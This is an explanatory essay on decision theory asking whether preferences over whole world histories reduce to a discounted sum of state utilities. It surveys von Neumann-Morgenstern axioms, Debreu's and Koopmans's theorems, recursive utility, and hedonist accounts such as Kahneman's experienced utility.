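# Whether preferences over world histories reduce to a discounted sum of preferences over world states

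## World states, histories and the claim that connects them

In decision theory, a world state is how things stand at one time, and a history is a sequence of world states that starts at a first moment and may or may not end. How much a state describes depends on the purpose. An economist who studies saving may record only what a household consumes in a given year, while a philosopher may mean the condition of the whole universe at an instant. Many of the things people care about are histories, such as a career, a friendship or the next century of a country's life. Many economists, computer scientists and philosophers nevertheless build the value of a history from the values of its states. They give each state a number, reduce that number more the later the state comes, and add up the results. The reduction claim is that this procedure completely captures preferences over histories.

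### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or more choice-worthy. A utility function represents an agent's preferences with numbers, assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most writers before the early twentieth century took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. In modern decision theory, utility need only represent what the agent prefers, whatever the reason for the preference.

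Many different sets of utilities fit the same ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. To find out how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists use lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An example is a coin toss that leads to one history on heads and a different history on tails. Most real choices are between lotteries, since people seldom know exactly what will follow from their actions.

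Schwarz describes how to measure the utility an agent assigns to a history. We assign utility 0 to a history A and utility 1 to a better history B, which is an arbitrary choice of zero and unit. To find the utility of a history C that falls between them, we look for the lottery between A and B that the agent finds exactly as good as C for certain. If that lottery has a 4/5 chance of A and a 1/5 chance of B, then C has utility 1/5.

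In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for this method to succeed. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B falls between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence, the condition with the most content, means that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields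 a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value (the probability-weighted average of the utilities) ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

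The four conditions apply to any kind of outcome, including states and whole histories. Bowling and colleagues take outcomes to be histories, which in their case are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. The theorem then yields a utility function over histories without assigning a value to any single moment.

Whether an agent's preferences look coherent can depend on whether outcomes are states or histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) describes an agent who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are states of being in a particular city, and the agent could always have stayed put, then it has paid $150 to end up where it started, which looks like a circular preference that violates transitivity. If the outcomes are histories,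 there is no circle, because the agent may simply like round trips. Ngo adds that even with states, the preference looks circular only if they are described coarsely, since the traveller comes back older and perhaps sunburned, which is strictly speaking a new state. Ngo knows of no theorem in this family that requires utility to attach to states rather than histories. Deriving the utility of a history from the utilities of its states therefore requires a further assumption, and the reduction claim is one such assumption.

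### The formula

Written out, the reduction claim is

U(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = u(s₀) + δ·u(s₁) + δ²·u(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the state now, s₁ the state one period from now, and so on; a period may be a second or a year. Capital U is the utility of the whole history. Small u is the period utility, the number that a single state receives, and it is the same function at every time. The discount factor δ is the fixed number by which a state's weight is multiplied for each period of delay. If δ is 1, a state counts equally whenever it comes. If δ is 0.9, a state one period away counts for 90 per cent of what it would count for now, and a state two periods away for 81 per cent. Economists often use a discount rate ρ instead, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent per period.

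Suppose a world has two states, good (u = 1) and bad (u = 0), three periods, and a discount factor δ of 0.9. The history good-bad-bad has a total of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The history bad-good-good has a total of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so it is better, even though its good states come later. Heavier discounting can reverse this ranking. With δ = 0.5, the second history has a total of only 0.75, so the first is better. The two totals are equal when δ is about 0.62.

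The claim is strong even in a world this small. There are eight possible histories, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows any eight numbers as their utilities. Two of those numbers only set the zero and the unit, so the agent's preferences determine the other six. Under the reduction claim, the preferences determine only one number, the discount factor.

Under the reduction claim, every state in a history adds its share to the total, not just the last, so a history that ends badly can still have a high total. The claim also requires the utility of each state, such as u(s₁) in the formula above, to depend only on that state. Without this requirement, the claim would be trivial. Bowling and colleagues show that one can write any utility function over histories as a sum by crediting each new step with the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, but the credit for each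 step then depends on everything that came before it.

### Four parts that can fail separately

The formula packs several assumptions together, and a critic of one may accept the others.

The least demanding part of the claim is that the value of a history is a sum of values at times, where each time may have its own way of valuing states. This depends on separability across times, which means that the ranking of two histories that differ only at some times does not depend on what they share at the other times. A sum requires separability because the terms that two histories share cancel in the comparison. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue 2002) has an example that shows how much this excludes. A diner who likes variety ranks Italian-then-Thai above Italian-then-Italian, but Thai-then-Italian above Thai-then-Thai. The first dinner is the same within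 each pair, but the diner's preference for the second night depends on what that first dinner was, which violates separability.

(The definition covers histories that differ at several times at once. Schwarz calls this strong separability, as against a weak version for differences at a single time. Someone could want more pleasure on every single day, and so satisfy the weak version, while the trade they would accept between Monday and Tuesday still varied with what happens on Wednesday.)

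The diner's case is open to a reply, though. Perhaps a second Italian dinner is just less enjoyable, and a history that listed enjoyments instead of dishes would add up perfectly well. Frederick and colleagues accordingly keep two assumptions apart. Under what they call consumption independence, a person's well-being in one period does not depend on what the person consumes in any other period. Under utility independence, the value of a whole sequence is the discounted sum of the well-being in each period, so that a steady life and a roller-coaster life with the same discounted total are equally good. The diner violates consumption independence and may have no quarrel with utility independence. A person who wants a steady life for its own sake rejects the sum even after the states record enjoyment directly. (One can try to put the missing facts about the past into the state as well, a manoeuvre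 with difficulties of its own.)

The discounted sum also assumes that the same period utility applies at every time. A person might value a life by adding up its years, yet prefer a year of parties to a quiet year at twenty and the quiet year at sixty. No single function u, however one weights it, gives both rankings. Frederick and colleagues think most economists would admit that a constant period utility is not sensible in many situations, because people's preferences change over time, and that economists often keep the assumption for convenience.

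One can also accept the sum and the single period utility but deny that the weights shrink by a constant factor. Suppose pleasure has a weight of 1 today and 0.5 on each of the next two days. Ten units of pleasure today then beat eleven units tomorrow, by 10 to 5.5. If we put a day without pleasure in front of both histories, delaying everything else by a day, the ten units are worth 5 and the eleven are still worth 5.5, so the preference reverses. These preferences are separable, since they come from a sum, but they violate stationarity, the condition that putting the same state in front of two histories, and so delaying both by a period, leaves their ranking unchanged. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, made stationarity one of his postulates about choice over an endless future. The person whose taste for parties fades violates it too, so stationarity depends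 on whether u is constant as well as on whether the discounting is. When u and δ are both constant, stationarity holds because the extra period multiplies both old totals by δ and adds the same amount to each.

The last part of the reduction claim is the assumption that the agent ranks lotteries over histories by the expected value of the same discounted sum. With the good and bad states from before, two periods and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose one coin toss leads to good-good (1.9) or bad-bad (0), and another leads to good-bad (1) or bad-good (0.9). Both have an expected total of 0.95, so under the reduction claim the agent must be indifferent. But a cautious agent might well prefer the second toss, which guarantees one good period. Such an agent need not be irrational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. If the agent's utility for a history is the square root of its total, for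 example, the agent's preferences meet all four conditions on lotteries. The formula still ranks every sure history correctly, but it is wrong about these gambles, because the second toss has an expected utility of about 0.97 and the first only 0.69.

### Three readings, and who holds them

People who use the formula mean different things by it. Some make the descriptive claim that people's actual preferences take this form. Others make a normative claim, either that rational preferences must take this form or that the formula gives how good a history really is. The most modest claim is that the formula is a good enough model, close enough to the truth for the purpose and much easier to work with than the alternatives. An experiment in which people choose against the formula is direct evidence against the descriptive claim. It counts much less against the normative claim, because defenders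 can answer that the subjects made a mistake. Modellers may already know about the discrepancy and find it acceptable.

Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum to economics in 1937. Frederick and colleagues report that he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that individuals behave this way and denied that it had any connection with welfare. Economists nevertheless soon adopted it both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, says that the motive for discounting at a constant rate in computer science has also historically been practical.

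Three groups defend the claim. Economists have proved that the formula follows from separability, stationarity and a few further conditions, and those who take the normative reading regard these conditions as reasonable demands on anyone who plans ahead. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, can interpret u as a moment's pleasure minus its pain, and set δ to 1 if they think that a pleasure's date doesn't affect its worth. Computer scientists who work on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards, define the program's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, and some of them accept Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be described this way.

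Holists deny that the separate values of the states determine the value of a history. Ngo gives an example that fits their view, in which an author wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it in each of the next thousand years. If each year with a reader scores 1 and there is no discounting, a book that goes unread in a single year scores 999 out of 1,000, even though it has failed by the author's own standard.

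## The economists' case from separable and stationary preferences

Samuelson's 1937 paper had a limited purpose. The argument that the discounted sum follows from reasonable conditions on preference came more than twenty years later.

### Samuelson's model

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility. Economists of the 1930s could infer from people's purchases which of two bundles of goods they preferred, but not by how much. Samuelson thought economists could measure this by observing how people spread their spending over time.

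In his thought experiment, a person receives a sum of money and decides how fast to spend it over a fixed period. Whatever remains earns interest at a rate r, and prices and tastes stay the same throughout. Samuelson assumed that the person maximizes the total of U(x)·e^(−πt) over all the moments t of the period, where x is the rate of spending at t and π is the rate at which the person discounts future utility. This is the continuous version of the discounted sum, with δ = e^(−π). The best spending plan then satisfies

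U′(x) = λ·e^((π − r)t)

Here U′(x) is marginal utility, the extra utility from spending slightly more at that moment, and λ is a constant that depends on the unit of utility. If r equals π, the right-hand side is constant, so the person spends at a steady rate. An experimenter could find π by varying the interest rate until spending is level. At any other interest rate, spending rises or falls, and the experimenter can infer the shape of U from its path. For example, if spending doubles in the time it takes the right-hand side to halve, doubling this person's spending halves their marginal utility.

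This works only if the person maximizes the total, which Samuelson doubted. He called the assumption arbitrary and wrote that the analysis had limitations "which almost certainly vitiate it even from a theoretical point of view". One was that satisfaction at each moment had to depend only on consumption at that moment. He made the discount rate constant for simplicity "in the first instance", but as Fievet observes, he never drops this simplification in the paper. He also noticed that a person with a constant rate who reconsiders the plan halfway through will keep to it.

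Samuelson therefore gave no reason to believe the formula. Later economists found a reason by starting from the agent's ranking of whole histories and asking what conditions the ranking must meet for the formula to represent it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces this approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries. The approach lets one judge each condition separately, without first deciding whether value adds up over time. Anyone who accepts all the conditions is committed to the formula, even if they began by thinking that only whole histories have value.

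### From separability to a sum

The first half of the argument derives a sum, though not yet a discounted one, using a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the theorem loosely: complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. It adds that at least three items must matter to the agent, and that a technical condition is necessary if there are uncountably many possibilities. This wording makes the finite case look easier than it is.

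Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a precise version, which is slightly more general than Debreu's own. Suppose there is a fixed, finite number of times, and that at least three of them matter, in the sense that a change at that time alone sometimes makes a difference to the agent. Suppose also that the set of possible states at each time is connected, which roughly means that it has no gaps. The amounts of money from 0 to 100 form a connected set if every fraction counts, but a set containing only "good" and "bad" does not. Then the agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and separable if and only if there are continuous functions v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each time, such that the agent ranks histories by

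v₀(s₀) + v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + …

Continuity here means that if the agent strictly prefers one history to another, sufficiently small changes to either do not reverse the preference.

An example shows why the theorem needs three times and connected sets. Suppose an agent cares about only two days, each with zero, one or two hours of sunshine, and always wants more sunshine on either day. These preferences are separable, because if two histories share one day's sunshine, the agent prefers the one with more on the other day, whatever the shared amount is. Now let (1, 0) stand for one hour on the first day and none on the second, and suppose the agent prefers

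- (1, 0) to (0, 1),
- (2, 1) to (1, 2), and
- (0, 2) to (2, 0).

If the values of the days added up, the first preference would mean that a first hour of sunshine is worth more on day one than on day two. The second would mean the same about a second hour. Two hours would then be worth more on day one, but the agent prefers to have them on day two. So no sum represents these preferences, although they are separable. Even if fractions of an hour were allowed, an agent with continuous preferences could still rank these histories this way.

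With two times, then, we need a further condition. Wakker uses the Thomsen condition: if an agent is indifferent between (a, t) and (b, s), and between (b, u) and (c, t), then they are indifferent between (a, u) and (c, s). Any preferences represented by a sum satisfy it, because adding the equations for the first two indifferences cancels the values of b and t.

Adding a third day does not guarantee a sum when the options are finite. Suppose the third day is either good or bad, and the agent always prefers a good one, comparing sunshine on the other two days only when the third day is the same in both options. These preferences are separable across all three days, but no sum represents them, because the agent still has the same three preferences about sunshine. If the quality of the third day could vary continuously, the theorem would rule this agent out, because continuity would require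 some tiny improvement on the third day to be worth less than an hour of sunshine on the first. It would also require some larger improvement to be worth exactly as much as that hour, and such trade-offs allow value on different days to be measured on a common scale.

Debreu's theorem does not apply to a world with only a good and a bad state. For finite sets of options, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the logician Dana Scott found the exact conditions for preferences to be representable as a sum in 1964. But Wakker points out that these conditions form an infinite sequence of axioms, so there is no straightforward way to test them. Each axiom excludes a pattern of preferences that would cancel out in a sum, like the three preferences about sunshine, and longer patterns need further axioms.

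Economists often call continuity and connectedness technical conditions, and Wakker agrees that observations could not refute them on their own. Combined with other conditions, however, they can have consequences that observations could refute. For example, separability allows the preferences of the agent with the all-important third day, but adding continuity rules them out. Wakker finds it "very bothersome" that the empirical meaning of such assumptions is usually unclear.

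The functions in the sum are almost unique. If two sums rank all histories the same way, multiplying every function in the first by the same positive number and adding constants gives the second.

### From a sum to constant discounting

Under Debreu's theorem, an agent can value states by one standard this year and a completely different one next year. Stationarity rules this out and leads to constant discounting.

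Take two histories x and y, and put a state a in front of each. The total for the longer version of x is

v₀(a) + v₁(x₀) + v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + …

The total for the longer version of y also begins with v₀(a), so this term doesn't affect the comparison, and the agent ranks the longer histories by the remaining sum, v₁(x₀) + v₂(x₁) + …. By stationarity, the agent ranks x and y in the same order as their longer versions. The original sum, v₀(x₀) + v₁(x₁) + …, also represents the ranking of x and y, so the two sums rank histories identically.

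We now have two sums that rank the same histories the same way, so they can differ only by constants and a single positive multiplier. We can remove the constants by giving a reference state the value 0 at every time. If δ is the multiplier, then v₁ = δ·v₀, v₂ = δ·v₁ = δ²·v₀, and in general vₜ = δᵗ·v₀. Writing u for v₀ gives the discounted sum.

The multiplier has to be the same at every step because otherwise a delay would change how the agent trades off one time against the next. The earlier example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on three successive days, violated stationarity because the multiplier was 0.5 from the first day to the second but 1 from the second to the third.

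The argument also shows that preferences over histories determine the discount factor, while preferences over single dated rewards do not. Suppose someone is indifferent between €1,000 now and €1,100 in a year, and shows the same pattern at other amounts and dates. A discount factor δ of 1/1.1 and a utility u proportional to money would explain this. A discount factor closer to 1 would explain it equally well if utility rises more slowly with money. Fievet cites a result of this kind by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Changing δ and u together in this way would change how the discounted sums rank some whole histories, so only one value of δ fits preferences over histories.

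For finite histories, the derivation allows δ to be any positive number. If δ is above 1, the agent gives more weight to later states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes δ as "a fixed number greater than 1", but this is a misprint for "greater than 0", since the chapter later discusses values of 1 and ½.

Endless histories are more restrictive. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, consider histories that eventually settle on one state and repeat it forever. Let R(a) be the value of an endless run of state a, counted from its beginning. Splitting off the first period gives

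R(a) = u(a) + δ·R(a)

If δ were 1, this equation would make u(a) equal to 0 for every a, so no state would matter. If δ is any other number, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − δ). When δ is above 1, the denominator is negative, so an endless run of a better state is worse. An agent with such a δ would prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days, but endless bread to endless cake. Requiring that a history with a better state at every time be better overall excludes this, so δ must be below 1.

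Economists do not need to assume impatience when they rank endless histories in this way, because it follows from the other conditions. This does not settle whether later times matter less, since one could instead reject some of the conditions as too strong for an endless future.

### Koopmans's postulates and the recursive form

Koopmans gave the first argument of this kind in 1960. He considered endless histories of consumption and assumed that a utility function ranks all of them. As HET Website explains them, his five postulates about this function were:

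- Continuity: slightly changing a history does not drastically change its utility.
- Sensitivity: some change to the first period alone makes a difference to utility.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first periods does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of continuations does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: putting the same first period in front of two histories leaves their ranking unchanged.
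- Boundedness: there is a best history and a worst one.

HET Website interprets the postulates as describing a social planner who compares the fortunes of successive generations, and regards sensitivity as partly an ethical condition. Without it, the planner might starve the first generation to death for a permanent improvement afterwards, reasoning that one generation is negligible among infinitely many. But the postulate is too weak to prevent this. It only requires that the first generation's consumption sometimes matters when everything later is the same. A planner who discounts the future very lightly would satisfy it and could still sacrifice the first generation for a large enough permanent gain. The postulate does exclude ranking histories by long-run average consumption, which ignores any finite stretch of time.

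The five postulates do not lead to a sum. HET Website arrives at one, but only by adding the assumption that utility is additively separable along the way. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, prove that conditions like Koopmans's lead to the weaker recursive form:

U(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = W(u(s₀), U(s₁, s₂, …))

The utility of a history is some function W of the utility of its first state and the utility of the rest. Becker and Boyd call W the aggregator. The ranking of first states does not depend on what follows, so one number, u(s₀), can represent the first state in every comparison. The ranking of continuations does not depend on the first state, so one number can also represent everything that follows. By stationarity, this number can be the utility that the continuation would have as a history of its own. The utility of the whole history must then be a function of these two numbers.

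The discounted sum is the special case in which W adds the first number to δ times the second. Becker and Boyd also discuss a function due to the economists Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes, which we can write as

U(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = e^(−u(s₀))·[U(s₁, s₂, …) − 1]

Here the weight on the future is e^(−u(s₀)). It is about 0.90 when u(s₀) is 0.1 and about 0.50 when u(s₀) is 0.7, so these agents become more impatient when they are better off.

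An agent of this kind can satisfy Koopmans's conditions without valuing histories by a sum. Suppose the agent can have utilities of either 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 0.9 in the first two periods. If every later period has a utility of 0.5, the even pair gives a total utility of about −1.54 and the uneven pair about −1.66, so the agent prefers the even pair. If every later period has a utility of 0.1, the totals are about −4.47 and −4.32, so the agent prefers the uneven pair. The agent's preference about the first two periods therefore depends on what comes after them, which can't happen if it values histories by a sum.

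To get a sum, Koopmans needed a further condition, which Becker and Boyd call extended independence. It requires that how the agent ranks combinations of states in the first two periods does not depend on anything from the third period onwards. With this condition, the ranking over any finite number of periods can be written as a sum, and stationarity makes it a discounted sum. Koopmans then extended the formula to histories that eventually become constant, and finally to all histories within fixed bounds.

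The recursive form is also enough for time consistency, since a person whose utility takes this form, with the same W and u at every date, will not want to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. So an argument that rational agents must be able to stick to their plans may support the recursive form, but it gives no reason to accept extended independence, which the discounted sum requires.

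### A shorter list of conditions

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the discounted sum needs less than Koopmans's presentation suggests. They keep stationarity and add a single separability condition, which they call initial-tradeoff independence. This is the same as extended independence, the condition about the first two periods.

Debreu's theorem requires separability for every group of times. The condition on the first and second periods is much weaker, but stationarity extends it to later periods. If we put a common state in front of all the histories, the condition becomes one on the second and third periods, and repeating this gives separability for every pair of neighbouring periods. Stationarity also means that the first state makes no difference to the ranking of what comes after it, so the periods from the second onwards form a separable group, as do those from the third onwards.

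The economist William Gorman proved that when two separable groups of times overlap, other groups formed from them are also separable, provided that preferences are continuous and the periods matter. For example, if periods one and two together are separable, and so are periods two and three, then periods one and three together are separable. Applying the theorem repeatedly shows that every group of times is separable.

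The short list also makes it clearer which condition a critic must reject. Someone who thinks the trade-off between this year and the next depends on how the rest of a life goes rejects initial-tradeoff independence. Someone who accepts that condition but thinks the trade-off between years forty and forty-one depends on the years before them must reject stationarity, because stationarity extends the condition from the first two periods to later ones.

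Bleichrodt and colleagues also correct a mistake in Koopmans's treatment of endless histories. Koopmans had suggested that dropping his fifth postulate, which says that there is a best and a worst history, would allow utilities without an upper limit. They show that his other assumptions still rule such utilities out. Suppose that states are amounts of money and that u has no upper limit. Then in some histories consumption grows so fast that the discounted sum is infinite, and each of these must be better than every history with a finite sum. There is no best history with a finite sum, because we can always add a little money in the first period, and no worst history with an infinite sum, because we can always take a little away. Koopmans's utility scale would therefore have a break between the two kinds of history, but he had assumed that it was an unbroken interval.

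Bleichrodt and colleagues solve this problem by not requiring the agent to rank every conceivable history. The ranking must include all histories that eventually become constant, and it may include others if they meet two conditions. First, each history must be exactly as good as some constant one. The second condition, which they call tail robustness, is that if a history is better (or worse) than a given constant one, it must remain so when we replace everything after some sufficiently late time with that constant state. The two conditions ensure that every discounted sum is finite, although neither is stated in terms of utilities or sums.

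Tail robustness can be a strong assumption if the economy grows. Suppose consumption can grow by 3 per cent per period forever, and period utility is proportional to consumption. The sum is then finite only if the agent discounts faster than utility grows, which requires δ to be below about 0.97.

### Which conditions are rational and which are convenient

Economists assume some of these conditions mainly to make the proofs work: continuity, connected sets of options, bounds on utility and the existence of an equally good constant history. Few would call someone irrational for violating them. But in an endless future, even continuity can involve a judgment about what matters, depending on which histories count as close, as Becker and Boyd explain. If two histories are close whenever they nearly agree over a long enough initial stretch, continuity by itself implies that the distant future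 has almost no influence on the ranking. It does not imply this if close histories must nearly agree in every period, as Koopmans assumed.

Bleichrodt and colleagues know of no other condition on preferences that is as simple as stationarity and has such powerful implications. They also call it the most critical condition empirically, because economists use it to falsify the model as well as to justify it. The usual argument that rationality requires stationarity is that it protects people from disagreeing with their future selves. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers an apparent counterexample in which this worry seems out of place. Someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, prefers wine today and none afterwards to no wine at all. If we add a day with wine to the start of both histories, they prefer the one with no more wine. These preferences violate stationarity,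 but they hardly seem foolish.

The textbook also gives an argument for separability. Suppose a list records everything an agent ultimately cares about, and one of the items is happiness. If two histories differ only in that the agent is happier in one of them, we would expect the agent to prefer that one. So if an agent's preferences are not separable, the list probably omits something the agent cares about. In the wine example, the missing item might be whether there was wine the day before.

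This argument supports only weak separability, which concerns one item at a time, but Debreu's theorem needs strong separability. The agent who cares about sunshine on two days always prefers more of it on either day, as the argument says, but still has no additive utility function. The Epstein and Hynes agent always prefers a better state at any single time, but how it trades off the first two periods depends on later periods. To show that either agent is irrational, we would need a reason why trade-offs between some times should never depend on what happens at other times.

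The economist John Hicks thought that consumption in successive periods is strongly complementary, so how much people would give up now for more consumption in some later year depends on what they expect to consume in the years just before and after it. Irving Fisher had already objected that a person's impatience should depend on the size and shape of their whole consumption path. Under the discounted sum, however, someone whose consumption is constant always trades this year's consumption against next year's at the rate 1/δ, whether they are rich or poor.

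Discounting utility at a constant rate leads to some strange predictions, according to Becker and Boyd. A consumer who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless that rate exactly equals the consumer's discount rate. If households differ in their discount factors, the most patient one ends up with all the capital, while the others consume nothing and spend their wages on servicing their debts. A recursive utility function can avoid these results by letting impatience vary with consumption. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey therefore argued in 1984 that the only reason to study the additive case was that it is easier to analyse.

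## The hedonists' case that a life is worth the sum of its moments

Economists derive the sum from conditions on preference and leave open what makes a state good, whereas hedonists start from the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The sum can then seem to follow almost at once, because people feel every pleasure and every pain at some time. A list of how a person feels at each moment of a life would therefore include everything that hedonists think can make the life better or worse, and the life as a whole seems to have nothing left to add. On this view, a long friendship matters because of the moments in which the friends enjoy it or enjoy remembering it.

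Hedonism also gives a reason to describe the variety-loving diner's evenings by enjoyment instead of by dish, which removes that apparent counterexample to separability.

### Pleasure as a quantity

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic account of how to measure pleasure. He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to a person depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it comes. Multiplying intensity by duration gives an amount, so three hours of pleasure at an intensity of 4 contain 12 units. Bentham distinguished fourteen simple kinds of pleasure, including those of the senses, of wealth and of piety, and thought they could all be compared in this way.

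In a footnote to a later edition, Bentham gave a verse for memorizing the list, which begins "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure". "Fruitful" and "pure" describe what comes after a pleasure. A fruitful pleasure tends to lead to more pleasure, and a pure one tends not to lead to pain. A sum over the whole life doesn't need separate entries for these, because it already includes the later pleasures and pains when they occur.

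William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's first four items into economics in *Theory of Pleasure and Pain*, a chapter of his book on political economy. Ten years later, the economist Francis Edgeworth put the idea in geometrical form in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure as a curve, sometimes near zero for hours and sometimes "momentarily springing up towards infinity". The quantity of happiness between two dates is the area between the curve and the zero line. His unit of height was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice.

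Edgeworth's area gives every moment the same weight, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Bentham's list is less clear, because it includes how soon a pleasure comes. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it reasonable to disregard nearness except where a nearer pleasure is also more certain. He argued that if I could forecast my feelings a year from now as surely as my feelings in the next minute, the two should matter equally to me. Most later hedonists have agreed. Koopmans's conditions require a factor below 1 only for endless histories, so they give no reason to discount the moments of a finite life.

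### A theorem about total pleasure

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, revived Bentham's meaning of "utility" and called it experienced utility. To show how it differs from the utility inferred from choices, they describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters. Judged by his choices, the toasters have equal utility, but the one that shocks him gives him lower experienced utility.

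Their theory starts from instant utility, also called moment utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels to the person at the time. They want to derive from it the total utility of a temporally extended outcome. An outcome can have one episode, like a medical procedure, or several separate ones, like a safari in Kenya and later evenings of showing slides and telling stories. The outcome's utility profile records instant utility at each moment, with the episodes joined end to end. Profiles don't include dates, because the theory uses "stopwatch time instead of calendar time".

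Kahneman and colleagues assume that total utility ranks all profiles completely, transitively and continuously. They add three axioms:

- Neutral stretches: adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Monotonicity in instant utility: raising instant utility at some moments never lowers total utility.
- Monotonicity in total utility: replacing part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

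The axiom about neutral stretches lets us compare profiles of different lengths by padding the shorter one with neutral time. The last axiom implies separability. If one afternoon has more total utility than another, it is better whatever the morning and evening are like.

The theorem says that total utility satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks profiles by

∫ v(x(t)) dt

Here x(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases as x rises and gives neutral moments a value of 0. The integral, the continuous version of a sum, is Edgeworth's area with the heights rescaled by v.

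The proof resembles the economists' argument. Kahneman and colleagues divide the available time into at least three equal intervals and consider profiles that are constant within each. By the last axiom, if two profiles share a beginning, their ranking does not depend on what that beginning is, and the same holds for a shared ending. Gorman's theorem, which Bleichrodt and colleagues also use, extends this to full separability, so a sum with a separate function for each interval can represent the ranking. The axiom about neutral stretches then implies that these functions are all the same. Adding a neutral hour before or after an hour of pleasure does not change the total value, so the pleasure is worth as much in the second hour as in the first.

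The discount factor of 1 comes from the neutral-stretch axiom, which seems to be only about adding neutral moments. Someone who discounts at a constant rate can accept stationarity, which compares two histories after both are delayed. That person would reject the neutral-stretch axiom, because it lets us delay one profile and not the other. Kahneman and colleagues explicitly assume time neutrality. They suggest that economists tolerate discounting because economists think about decisions, which people make at a particular date, when near outcomes seem more important. But the total pleasure in an episode is the same whenever we assess it.

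### Why the scale must be more than ordinal

An ordinal scale only ranks moments by how good they feel, which is not enough for adding them. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers someone who judges that one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. Suppose this person must choose between four minutes at −5 and seven minutes at −3. Adding the ratings gives −20 and −21, so the four minutes look less bad. But by the person's judgment, four minutes at −5 are as bad as eight minutes at −3, which is worse than seven. Replacing −5 with −6 and keeping −3 gives the right answer, with totals of −24 and −21.

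Both sets of numbers put the moments in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone which set to add. The function v rescales the numbers by comparing levels of pain according to how much longer the milder one would have to last to be equally bad.

The choice of zero also affects which pleasure has the higher total. One hour at 6 gives a total of 6, and two hours at 4 give 8. If we subtract 3 from every rating, the totals become 3 and 2, so the single hour now comes out ahead, although the differences between ratings haven't changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, but here the neutral state fixes the zero, and only the unit is arbitrary.

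Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral experience is constant, even though different stimuli can produce it. They compare pleasure with temperature. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Mitrouchev is less sure that people can keep track of the neutral experience as their circumstances change, and gives the example of someone who becomes rich enough for caviar and gets less pleasure from tuna. If the person really enjoys tuna less, their rating of it should fall. The ratings go wrong only if the person also starts to use "neutral" for a feeling they would once have called pleasant.

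In the basic theorem, instant utility supplies only an order and a zero for v, so the rest of v's scale comes from judgments about whole profiles. Someone who thinks agony deserves far more weight than its intensity suggests can therefore satisfy all three axioms with a v that falls steeply for severe pain. This person adds up the values of moments rather than amounts of pleasure and pain.

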